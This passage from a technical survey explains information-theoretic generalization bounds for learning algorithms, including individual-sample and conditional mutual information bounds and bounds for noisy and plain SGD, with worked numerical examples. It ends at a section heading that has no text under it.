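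Xu and Raginsky avoid the problem by splitting the data. The learner uses the inputs in the first half to reduce the class to one hypothesis for each way of labelling them, then picks the hypothesis with the lowest loss on the second half. With 5,000 inputs in the first half, only 5,001 thresholds remain. Given the first half, the output therefore reveals at most $\log5{,}001\approx8.5$ nats about the second, and the chosen hypothesis's expected loss exceeds its average loss on the second half by at most 0.029. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, also condition on known data, but they measure only how much the output reveals about which members of a known pool were used for training. Banerjee and Montúfar note that this quantity cannot exceed $n\log2$ nats.

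## Measuring information per example or against a known pool of data

A sample average has infinite $I(S;W)$ even though no single example moves it far. Two other measures of information can be finite in such cases. One is how much the output reveals about a single example to someone who knows none of the others. The other is how much the output reveals about which examples from a known pool the algorithm trained on.

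### One example at a time

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, start by writing the expected gap as an average over examples:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\ell(W,Z_i)].$$

Each term would be zero if $W$ and $Z_i$ were independent, so the decoupling lemma applies with $X=Z_i$ and $Y=W$. If the loss of every fixed hypothesis is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, then

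$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}.$$

The bound has no $1/n$ under the root because each term involves one loss instead of an average of $n$. It shrinks with more data only if $I(W;Z_i)$ does.

This individual-sample bound is never larger than the basic one. By the chain rule, $I(S;W)$ is the sum of the terms $I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{<i})$. Since $Z_i$ is independent of the earlier examples, each term equals $I(W,Z_{<i};Z_i)$, which is at least $I(W;Z_i)$. The individual terms $I(W;Z_i)$ therefore sum to at most $I(S;W)$. Because the square root is concave, the average of $\sqrt{I(W;Z_i)}$ over the $n$ examples is then at most $\sqrt{I(S;W)/n}$.

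The earlier algorithm outputs whether the number of heads among 10,000 coin flips is odd. This output reveals nothing about any single flip to someone who knows none of the others, so $I(W;Z_i)=0$ and the bound correctly gives an expected gap of zero.

The expected gap can be zero because large gaps of opposite sign cancel. Suppose labels are fair coin flips, and inputs come from a set so large that no two examples share one. The algorithm flips a fair coin. On heads it gives every training input its correct label, on tails the wrong one, and it labels all other inputs at random. Given any single training example, the output is still completely random, so $I(W;Z_i)=0$. But the training error is 0 on heads and 1 on tails, while the true error is 1/2, so the absolute gap is always 1/2.

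### The mean of a Gaussian

Let the $n$ training examples be Gaussian with unknown mean $m$ and variance $v$. The algorithm returns their average $w$, and the loss on an example $z$ is $(w-z)^2$. The expected loss is $v+v/n$ on new data and $v-v/n$ on the training data, so the expected gap is $2v/n$.

As in the earlier sample-average example, $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Knowing one example, however, lowers the variance of $W$ only from $v/n$ to $v(n-1)/n^2$. For jointly Gaussian variables, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances:

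$$I(W;Z_i)=\frac12\log\frac n{n-1}\approx\frac1{2n}.$$

With 10,000 examples this is 0.00005 nats, and all the individual terms together come to only half a nat.

The squared error is not sub-Gaussian, because very large values are too common. Bu and colleagues need only its lower tail to bound the gap from above, and there it behaves like a sub-Gaussian variable with $\sigma=\sqrt2\,v(n+1)/n$. Their bound is

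$$\frac{v(n+1)}n\sqrt{2\log\frac n{n-1}}\approx v\sqrt{\frac2n}.$$

For $v=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound equals 0.014, while the true gap is 0.0002. The bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ because it takes the square root of information of order $1/n$.

Applying the argument to the excess loss closes the difference. Subtract from each loss that of the best hypothesis, $m$:

$$r(w,z)=(w-z)^2-(m-z)^2=(w-m)^2-2(w-m)(z-m).$$

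The expected gap stays the same, because a fixed hypothesis has the same expected loss on training data and new data, but the fluctuations become much smaller. Since $W$ is typically within about $\sqrt{v/n}$ of $m$, the excess loss has a standard deviation of about $2v/\sqrt n$. Using this as $\sigma$ gives a bound of about $2v/n$, which matches the true gap. *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) assumes more generally that the excess loss is sub-Gaussian with a $\sigma$ that may shrink as $n$ grows.

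In the Gaussian example, a rigorous version needs no sub-Gaussian assumption. With $F=-r/(2v)$, the term $\log\mathbb{E}_Qe^F$ in the Donsker–Varadhan formula is exactly zero, so the formula bounds the gap by $v\log\frac n{n-1}+\frac vn$. This agrees with the true value to four significant figures at $n=10{,}000$. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) also proves that mutual information gives a lower bound of the same order in this example.

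In other problems the true gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bu and colleagues consider standard Gaussian points in the plane and an algorithm that returns the direction $w$ of their average, with loss $-\langle w,z\rangle$. The gap is $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, or 0.0125 for 10,000 points. $I(S;W)$ is again infinite, but for large $n$, $I(W;Z_i)$ is about $\pi/(4n)$, and the individual-sample bound with $\sigma=1$ also gives 0.0125.

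The individual terms are also easier to estimate because the dimension of $Z_i$ does not grow with $n$. Bu and colleagues estimated them for logistic regression with two features by training on 5,000 independent datasets. For a network with millions of weights, estimating even $I(W;Z_i)$ is very hard.

### A pool of pairs and n coin flips

Steinke and Zakynthinou note that a single data point from a continuous distribution contains infinite information. An algorithm that reveals one training example therefore has infinite $I(S;W)$, although this barely affects generalization. To avoid this problem, they measure how well someone could recognise the training data rather than reconstruct it.

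The construction begins with $n$ pairs of examples $(Z_i^0,Z_i^1)$, all drawn independently from $\mu$. Call this pool of $2n$ examples $\tilde Z$. For each pair, a fair coin flip $U_i$ picks the member that goes into the training set, so $S=(Z_1^{U_1},\dots,Z_n^{U_n})$. The algorithm trains on $S$, and an observer who knows the whole pool tries to infer the flips from the output. The conditional mutual information of the algorithm is

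$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\mid\tilde Z).$$

The pool exists only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect the other $n$ examples. The training set is still a sample of $n$ independent draws.

CMI is at most $n\log2$ because information about the flips cannot exceed their entropy, which is $n\log2$ for $n$ fair flips. An algorithm that reveals $k$ of its training examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of $k\log2$ nats, or $k$ bits.

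CMI also never exceeds $I(S;W)$. The pool and the flips determine $S$, and the output depends on them only through $S$, so the chain rule gives

$$I(S;W)=I(\tilde Z;W)+I(U;W\mid\tilde Z).$$

The last term is the CMI. The first term is the information the output contains about the pool itself, and it is the infinite part in the examples above.

### From coin flips to the gap

For a loss between 0 and 1, write $D_i(w)=\ell(w,Z_i^1)-\ell(w,Z_i^0)$. The held-out member of each pair is a fresh test point, so the expected gap equals the expected difference between the average held-out loss and the average training loss:

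$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(-1)^{U_i}D_i(W)\Big].$$

Now fix the pool and replace the real flips with new ones, independent of $W$. Every term then has mean zero and lies between $-1/n$ and $1/n$, which makes it $1/n$-sub-Gaussian. The $n$ terms are independent for a fixed hypothesis, so their sum is $1/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian. The decoupling lemma, with the flips as $X$ and the output as $Y$, bounds the expected gap for this pool by $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ is the information for the fixed pool. Averaging over pools and using the concavity of the square root gives

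$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}n}.$$

When CMI equals $I(S;W)$, the CMI bound is twice the basic bound, $\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$, so it is tighter only when CMI is less than a quarter of $I(S;W)$. At the maximum CMI of $n\log2$, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous.

When the training loss is zero, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove the stronger result

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(W)\le\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{n\log2},$$

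which is informative whenever CMI is below its maximum. With a CMI of 100 nats and 10,000 examples, the square-root bound is 0.14 and this one is 0.014.

KL divergence belongs to a family called the $f$-divergences, each of which averages some function of the ratio of two probabilities. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional $f$-Information* (2024) derives bounds by replacing KL with other $f$-divergences in the same construction.

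### Compression schemes, VC classes and thresholds

Once the pool is known, the algorithm may have few possible outputs, and CMI is at most the logarithm of their number. A compression scheme of size $k$ selects $k$ of its training examples and computes its output from those alone. The selected examples form one of at most $(2n)^k$ subsets of the pool, so $\mathrm{CMI}\le k\log(2n)$. For $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 99 nats.

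For a class of VC dimension $d$, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of ways to label the $2n$ pool inputs to $e^2n^d$. Many hypotheses can give the same labels, however, so this does not limit the number of outputs. For example, a learner of thresholds could choose a correct threshold and encode the training set in its later decimal places. The learner's CMI would then be close to $n\log2$, though those digits hardly affect its predictions.

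Steinke and Zakynthinou exclude such encodings with a tie-breaking rule. The algorithm ranks all hypotheses before seeing any data and returns the highest-ranked one among those with the lowest training error. Suppose it returns $h$. Relabel the whole pool with the predictions of $h$, and let $h'$ be the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits all the new labels. Since $h$ also fits these labels, $h'$ ranks at least as high as $h$. On the training inputs, $h'$ makes the same predictions as $h$, so it has the same training error. If $h'$ ranked higher than $h$, the algorithm would have returned $h'$ instead, so $h'=h$.

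Each labelling of the pool therefore corresponds to at most one output, and

$$\mathrm{CMI}\le d\log n+2.$$

With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, CMI is at most 94 nats and the expected generalization gap is at most 0.14. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjecture that an algorithm that only approximately minimises training error can avoid the factor $\log n$.

Learning a threshold shows that the CMI can be small even when $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Suppose some threshold labels every example correctly, and the algorithm returns the smallest training input with label 1. On continuous data $I(S;W)$ is infinite, because the output is itself a training input. To bound the CMI, list the pool inputs with label 1 in increasing order. The first is in the training set, and is therefore the output, with probability 1/2. If it is held out, the output is the second, unless that is also held out, and so on down the list.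 The probabilities fall at least as fast as $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$, apart from a possible last term that equals the one before it. The entropy of the output given the pool, and therefore the CMI, is below $2\log2\approx1.4$ nats.

The zero-training-loss bound then gives an expected error below $2/n$, or 0.0002 for 10,000 examples. The true expected error is at most $1/(n+1)$, so the CMI bound is within about a factor of two of the true error when many examples have label 1.

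### When the pool reveals too much

CMI gives a loose bound for the sample average. Given the pool, almost every sequence of flips produces a different average, so the output reveals every flip. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2020), in *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error*, point this out for the Gaussian mean, where CMI is $n\log2$ at every sample size $n$. The same happens with examples drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, where the loss is bounded and the theorem applies. The CMI bound stays at 1.18, while the individual-sample bound is about 0.005 for 10,000 examples.

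Zhou and colleagues let the observer see only the pair in question. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2I(W;U_i\mid Z_i^0,Z_i^1)}.$$

The other $n-1$ training examples now act as noise. Swapping the two members of a pair shifts the average by about $\sqrt{2v}/n$, but the unknown examples make it vary by about $\sqrt{v/n}$, 71 times as much at $n=10{,}000$. The information about each flip falls from 0.69 nats to about $1/(4n)$, and the bound is again of order $1/\sqrt n$. Showing the observer less of the pool never increases the information about $U_i$, because knowing the other pairs can only help the observer infer the flip from the output.

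### Information in predictions and losses

The derivation of the CMI bound uses $W$ only through its losses on the pool. Any other information in the parameters about the training set, such as in digits that never affect a prediction, loosens the bound unnecessarily. This is a serious problem for neural networks because, when training is deterministic, almost every training set leads to different weights, so CMI is at or near its maximum.

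Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, replace the parameters with the trained model's predictions on the pool inputs. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, use the losses on the pool, a variant that Steinke and Zakynthinou had proposed. The parameters determine the predictions, and the predictions together with the known labels determine the losses. By the data-processing inequality, which states that computing one quantity from another cannot add information,

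$$I(\text{losses};U\mid\tilde Z)\le I(\text{predictions};U\mid\tilde Z)\le I(W;U\mid\tilde Z).$$

The same proof works for either of the smaller quantities, so either can replace CMI in the bound. In two-class problems with 0–1 loss, predictions and losses carry the same information once the labels are known. With ten classes, the losses can carry less because they do not show which wrong class the model predicted.

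The predictions must cover both members of each pair. The memorising rule has a large gap, but it always answers 0 on inputs it has not stored, so its held-out predictions contain no information about the flips.

For a VC class, measuring the information in the predictions removes the need for a tie-breaking rule. Any algorithm's predictions on the pool form one of at most $(2en/d)^d$ patterns when $2n>d+1$. With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the information is at most 86 nats and the expected gap is at most 0.13, even for the learner that encodes its training set in the decimal places.

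### One pair at a time

The argument also works separately for each pair. Let $I_i(\tilde Z)$ be the information that the two losses on pair $i$ contain about $U_i$, for a fixed pool. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2I_i(\tilde Z)}.$$

Harutyunyan and colleagues consider groups of $m$ pairs and prove that the bound never decreases as $m$ grows, so single pairs are the best choice. The information is also easiest to estimate for single pairs. Under 0–1 loss, a pair's two losses have four possible combinations and the flip has two values, so one can fix a pool, repeat the flips and the training many times, and count how often each of the eight outcomes occurs. This is practical even for a deterministic network with millions of weights.

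A short argument proves the zero-training-loss bound for 0–1 loss. If the model errs on the held-out member of a pair, the losses reveal the flip, because the model never errs on the training member. Otherwise both losses are zero, and the uncertainty about the flip is at most $\log2$. If the held-out error has probability $p$, the losses therefore carry at least $p\log2$ nats. Averaging over pairs and pools gives

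$$\mathbb{E}\,L(W)\le\frac1{n\log2}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,I_i(\tilde Z).$$

For the memorising rule, the losses reveal the flip unless both labels in the pair are 0. The average information is three quarters of $\log2$, which gives a bound of 0.75 on the error rate. The true error rate is 0.5, and the CMI bound is 1.

Hellström and Durisi also cover small but non-zero training loss. Let $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)$ be the KL divergence between coins with heads probabilities $a$ and $b$, let $\hat L$ be the expected training loss and $L$ the expected loss on new data. With new, independent flips, each member of a pair is equally likely to count as training data, so the expected training loss becomes $(\hat L+L)/2$. The information limits how far the real training loss can lie from this value:

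$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\hat L\,\Big\|\,\frac{\hat L+L}2\Big)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,I_i(\tilde Z).$$

The KL bound improves most on the square-root bound when error rates are near zero, where a small difference between two probabilities produces a comparatively large divergence. Suppose a model never errs on its training data and errs on each held-out example with probability 5%. Each pair of losses then carries $0.05\log2\approx0.035$ nats of information. The square-root bound on the error rate is 26%, the KL bound is 6.8%, and the zero-training-loss bound is exactly 5%. If the training error is instead 1% and each pair carries 0.03 nats, the zero-training-loss bound no longer applies, the square-root bound is 25%, and the KL bound is 10%.

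Measuring the information in predictions does not help when a deterministic model outputs a continuous number. In the sample-average problem, the prediction is $W$ itself, which still reveals every flip. Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the predictions, but only in the analysis. More noise hides the flips better but moves the noisy model's losses further from the real model's.

Let $b$ be the root-mean-square change in the prediction at $Z_i$ when another draw replaces $Z_i in the training set. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $\Lambda$ times any change in the prediction. If each prediction is a single number, the best noise level bounds the expected gap by $2\sqrt{2\Lambda b}$. For the average of 10,000 numbers spread evenly over $[0,1]$, this bound is 0.026. Although $b$ is closely related to pointwise hypothesis stability, the direct stability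 argument gives a tighter bound here, 0.0002, because $\gamma\le2/n$.

### Bounds for a single training set

For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the expected squared gap by $(3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2)/n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap then stays within a margin that grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the VC class with $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the margin is 0.75 at $\delta=0.05$ and uninformative at $\delta=0.0005$. Like $I(S;W)$, CMI is an average, so it can be small even for an algorithm that occasionally overfits completely.

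Hellström and Durisi obtain a logarithmic dependence on $\delta$ by measuring the divergence for the actual pool and flips instead of its average. Let $K$ be the KL divergence from the distribution of the losses given the pool and the flips to their distribution given the pool alone. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average held-out loss exceeds the average training loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2{n-1}\Big(K+\log\frac{\sqrt n}\delta\Big)},$$

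where both losses are averages over the algorithm's random numbers. For the same VC class, $K$ is itself at most $86+\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Splitting the failure probability between the two statements gives a margin of 0.14 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.15 at $\delta=0.0005$.

This bound must use the losses on all the pairs together, as the algorithm that labels its training inputs either all correctly or all wrongly shows. On any one pair, both losses look like fair coin flips regardless of which member was in the training set, so $I_i(\tilde Z)=0$, but the absolute gap is 1/2 in every run.

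## How much noisy gradient training reveals about its data

Plain SGD can have infinite $I(S;W)$, but continuous noise can make it finite. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to every step of SGD:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(W_t,Z_{i_t})+s_t\xi_t.$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables, one for each parameter, and $s_t^2$ is the noise variance. The usual choice is $s_t^2=2\eta_t/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a higher $\beta$ means less noise.

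### Adding up the steps

In *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) bound $I(S;W)$ by adding up the information that each step reveals about the data. They assume that no gradient is longer than $\Lambda$, which gradient clipping can enforce. They also assume that the choice of the next example does not depend on the current parameters, although it may depend on the data and on earlier choices. This excludes, for example, a procedure that always trains on the example with the highest current loss.

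The loss need not be convex or smooth. The gradients can come from a different loss than the one in the generalization gap, so the result can bound a classifier's error rate when training uses a smooth substitute for it.

The output is a function of the path $W_1,\dots,W_{T+1}$, so it cannot reveal more than the whole path does. The path depends on $S$ only through the examples drawn. By the chain rule, the information in the path is a sum over steps, and each term compares two entropies. The first is the entropy $h$ of $W_{t+1}$ given the earlier path. The second is its entropy given the examples as well, which is just the entropy of the noise. Dropping all of the earlier path except $W_t$ can only increase the first, so

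$$I(S;W)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\big[h(W_{t+1}\mid W_t)-h(s_t\xi_t)\big].$$

(The paper claims that dropping the earlier path leaves the entropy unchanged. This can fail, because earlier parameters also carry information about the data, but the proof needs only the inequality.)

Each step now works like a noisy communication channel, with the gradient as the signal. Given $W_t$, the mean squared length of the movement $W_{t+1}-W_t$ is at most $\eta_t^2\Lambda^2+ds_t^2$. Among all distributions with a given mean squared length, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Putting this into the sum gives

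$$I(S;W)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2\Lambda^2}{ds_t^2}\right)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2\Lambda^2}{2s_t^2}.$$

The last expression does not depend on the number of parameters. For a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian loss, the basic mutual-information bound then becomes

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\sigma\Lambda\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2}{s_t^2}}.$$

Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, $\Lambda=1$, the step size is 0.01, the noise variance equals the step size, and $n=50{,}000$. Each step reveals at most 0.005 nats. After 10,000 steps the total is at most 50 nats, and the bound on the expected gap is 0.022. After a million steps, or 20 passes over the data, the bound is 0.22. The bound grows like $\sqrt T$ at a constant step size, while the stability bound for plain SGD on non-convex losses grows exponentially.

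These figures are for the expected gap. The high-probability version of the bound divides the mutual information by $\delta$, so with 50 nats the margin is 0.10 at $\delta=0.05$ but grows to 1.0 at $\delta=0.0005$, which is uninformative.

Pensia and colleagues also cover momentum by treating the parameters and the running sum of gradients as a single vector of length $2d$. With noise added to both, the bound on the information doubles and the bound on the gap grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

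### What the noise costs

Noise variance equal to the step size corresponds to $\beta=2$, which is a very high temperature. After 10,000 steps, the gradients have moved the parameters by at most 100 in total. The noise has moved each parameter by about 10, so with a million parameters it has moved the whole vector by about 10,000.

For convex losses and constant $\eta$ and $s$, Pensia and colleagues show that the noise adds $ds^2/(2\eta)$ to plain SGD's bound on how far the averaged parameters' training loss can exceed the minimum. With $s^2=\eta$, this term is $d/2$, so the guarantee is useless for all but the smallest models. Let $R$ be the distance from the start to the minimiser of the training loss. Choosing $s$ and $\eta$ to balance the cost of the noise against the bound on the gap limits the expected excess risk to

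$$2R\Lambda\sqrt{\frac1{2T}+\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{R\Lambda\sqrt n}}.$$

For $R=\Lambda=1$, $\sigma=1/2$, ten parameters and 50,000 examples, this stays above 0.16 however long training lasts.

Bu and colleagues note that people often set $\beta$ in proportion to $n$, which makes the noise much smaller. If $\beta=50{,}000$ in the running example, each training step of a large model can reveal 125 nats, and the bound reaches 1 after 800 steps. Later papers tightened the analysis by counting less information for each step.

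### Counting only the steps that use an example

Bu and colleagues apply their individual-sample bound, which replaces $I(S;W)$ with the information about one example at a time. Fix the order in which training draws the examples. Each step then adds a noisy signal from a single example, so the path reveals something new about $Z_i$ only at the steps that use it. Writing $\mathcal{T}_i$ for those steps, they obtain

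$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\frac{\sigma\Lambda}n\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_i}\frac{\eta_t^2}{s_t^2}},$$

where the expectation is over the order of the examples.

In the running example with $\beta=2$, suppose each pass uses every example once. After 10,000 steps, a fifth of the examples have contributed one step each and the rest none, which lowers the bound from 0.022 to 0.010. After a million steps, every example has contributed 20 steps and the bound is 0.22, as before. The improvement comes from the concavity of the square root, so it disappears when all examples have contributed equally.

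The gain lasts longer when the step size shrinks. With $\eta_t=c/t$ and $s_t^2=\eta_t$, the first steps are by far the largest, but each now contributes to the bound's term for only one example. Bu and colleagues tighten the bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ this way. For $c=1$ and 20 passes over 50,000 examples, the bound falls from 0.0086 to 0.0064.

### Disagreement between gradients

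The constant $\Lambda$ is the length of the longest possible gradient, which may be far greater than that of any gradient in training. Much of an actual gradient can also be predicted from the other examples. Suppose the loss is $(w-z)^2/2$, the examples have mean 0 and variance 1, and training starts at $w=100$. At the start, every example's gradient is close to 100, and two examples' gradients typically differ by only about 1. The part they share reveals almost nothing about any one example.

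Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, use this predictability. Imagine an observer who knows every training example except $Z_i$, as well as the order of the batches. At a step without $Z_i$, the observer can compute the gradient exactly. At a step with $Z_i$, the observer substitutes the average gradient of the other $n-1$ examples. The error depends on the disagreement

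$$q_{i,t}=\nabla\ell(W_t,Z_i)-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla\ell(W_t,Z_j).$$

With $b$ examples per batch, the real step and the forecast are Gaussians with the same variance $s_t^2$ and means $\eta_t\lVert q_{i,t}\rVert/b$ apart. Their KL divergence is $\eta_t^2\lVert q_{i,t}\rVert^2/(2b^2s_t^2)$. Adding up the steps gives, for a loss between 0 and $M$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\le\frac M{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_i}\frac{\eta_t^2}{b^2s_t^2}\,\overline{\lVert q_{i,t}\rVert^2}},$$

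where the bar denotes an average over the starting point and the injected noise. (The printed bound is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because of a slip in the one-step divergence.)

Telling the observer about the other examples can only increase the information the output adds about $Z_i$. But the bound then contains quantities one can measure during training and no longer requires bounded gradients. In experiments by Negrea and colleagues, the squared disagreement was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient, and a hundredfold reduction makes the bound ten times smaller.

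The benefit is especially large when every step uses the full training set, as in Langevin dynamics without random batches. Then $b=n$, and replacing one example changes each step by only $1/n$ of a gradient. With $\beta=n=50{,}000$, a step size of 0.01 and disagreements of length 1, the bound after 10,000 steps is 0.016, compared with 3.5 from the formula of Pensia and colleagues.

### Guessing which of two examples was used

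The sum in the previous bound keeps growing with every step, even after the path has revealed everything about an example. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) avoids this double counting by giving the observer $n$ known pairs of examples. The observer also knows which member of each pair was used for training in all but one pair, so the only unknown is the coin flip that chose between the two examples in that pair.

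The analysis covers Langevin dynamics on the full training set. At each step, the observer works out how much noise would be needed to explain the path so far under each of the two candidates. The candidate that requires less noise is more likely to be the training example. The observer then predicts the next step using an average of the two candidates' gradients, weighted by these probabilities.

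Let $\zeta_t$ be the difference between the two gradients and $\pi_t$ the weight on the wrong candidate. The forecast misses by $\eta_t\pi_t\lVert\zeta_t\rVert/n$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\le\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2}{s_t^2}\,\overline{\pi_t^2\lVert\zeta_t\rVert^2}},$$

where the outer expectation includes a random choice of pair.

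If the observer learns nothing, $\pi_t$ stays at $1/2$ and the bound has the same form as the one based on disagreement, though it is slightly larger because two gradients usually differ more from each other than one does from an average. If the path reveals which example was used for training, $\pi_t$ tends to zero and the sum stops growing. A large difference between the gradients therefore adds more to the bound at first, but also helps the observer identify the training example sooner.

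If the steps are small and the observer weighs the evidence correctly, the per-step terms for one pair add up to the information in the path about the coin flip, which is at most $\log2$ nats. A pair therefore contributes at most about $\sqrt{2\log2}\approx1.18$ to the average. The bound is still uninformative if the observer can identify every training example, but a few unusual examples can no longer dominate it. Suppose 5% of pairs would each contribute 5 if the observer didn't learn, and the rest would contribute 0.01. The limit lowers the bound from 0.26 to 0.07.

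### Noise that exists only in the proof

Most people train with plain SGD. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the analysis can add the noise after the fact. Let $W$ be the output of plain SGD and $\tilde W=W+\text{noise}$, where the noise is independent of the data and the run. Adding and subtracting the losses of $\tilde W$ gives

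$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]={}&\mathbb{E}[L(\tilde W)-L_S(\tilde W)]\\&+\mathbb{E}\big[(L_S(\tilde W)-L_S(W))-(L(\tilde W)-L(W))\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the generalization gap of a noisy algorithm, so the mutual-information bound applies to it. The second is the difference between how much the noise raises the training loss and how much it raises the loss on new data. More noise reduces the mutual information but usually increases the second term.

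To bound the information, the proof adds the noise gradually, with variance $s_t^2$ at step $t$:

$$\tilde W_{t+1}=\tilde W_t-\eta_tg_t+s_t\xi_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient at the real parameters $W_t$, so the noise never affects training. An observer who sees only the noisy path has to forecast $g_t$ without knowing $W_t$. Neu and colleagues forecast it with the gradient of the expected loss at the noisy parameters $\tilde W_t$. This forecast is off partly because the batch differs from the population and partly because $\tilde W_t$ differs from $W_t$. The second source of error grows as the noise accumulates.

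Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed the second part by forecasting with a fixed vector, such as the average of $g_t$ over all training sets and runs. Let $V_t$ be the mean squared distance between $g_t$ and that average. The same comparison of Gaussians gives $I(S;\tilde W)\le\sum_t\eta_t^2V_t/(2s_t^2)$, and therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2V_t}{s_t^2}}+|\text{penalty}|.$$

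In return, $V_t$ also includes differences between gradients that arise only because separate runs have reached different parameters.

Real noise affects the model, and one must choose its level before training. Here the bound holds for every sequence $s_1,\dots,s_T$ fixed independently of the data, so the analyst can look for the sequence that gives the smallest bound without retraining.

### The trade-off and flat minima

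A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Let $H$ be the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss at $W$, one for each parameter, averaged over runs. Noise of variance $v$ in each parameter raises the training loss by about $vH/2$. If the noise does not lower the expected loss on new data, the penalty's contribution to an upper bound on the gap is at most about $vH/2$. With the same variance $s^2$ at every step, $v=Ts^2$, and the bound becomes

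$$\frac\sigma s\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\eta_t^2V_t}n}+\frac{Ts^2H}2.$$

The first term falls as $s$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the closed form that Wang and Mao obtained:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\lesssim\frac32\left(\frac{\sigma^2TH}n\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t^2V_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

A flatter minimum tolerates more noise, which hides more of the training data. But the bound is proportional to the cube root of $H$, so $H$ must fall by a factor of 8 to halve the bound. With $n=50{,}000$, $\sigma=1/2$, $V_t=1$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.55 for $H=1$ and 0.055 for $H=0.001$. $H$ is the sum of the curvature over all the parameters, so it can be large even if each parameter contributes little.

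The bound also grows with training time, in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ when $\eta$, $V_t$ and $H$ are constant. For one pass over the data, it shrinks as $n$ grows only if $\eta$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but larger steps often lead SGD to flatter minima, so the formula alone does not show which step size is better.

Neu and colleagues caution that their result explains how flatness can help once SGD has found a flat minimum, but not why SGD finds one. A standard objection to flatness-based explanations is that rescaling the parameters can change the flatness without changing the model's predictions. They partly answer this by allowing more noise in some directions than in others, so that the noise can match the shape of the minimum.

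The factor $T$ appears in the penalty because the noise accumulates. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding fresh noise to each $W_t$ instead, so that the penalty depends only on the last step's noise. However, fresh noise cannot hide many small movements in the same direction.

For example, let $z$ be standard Gaussian and let the loss be $-wz$, with $w$ clipped to lie between $-10$ and $10$. Starting from $w = 0$, a thousand full-batch steps of size 0.001 on 100 examples set $w$ to the average of the examples. The expected generalization gap is 0.01. Fresh noise with standard deviation 2 leaves the average loss practically unchanged, so the penalty is almost zero. The bound of Xiong and colleagues for sub-Gaussian losses is then at most 0.0016, which is below the true gap, so the bound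 cannot hold in general. If the noise instead accumulates to a standard deviation of 2 over the thousand steps, the bound of Wang and Mao is 0.05, which is valid.

### Noise that follows the training history

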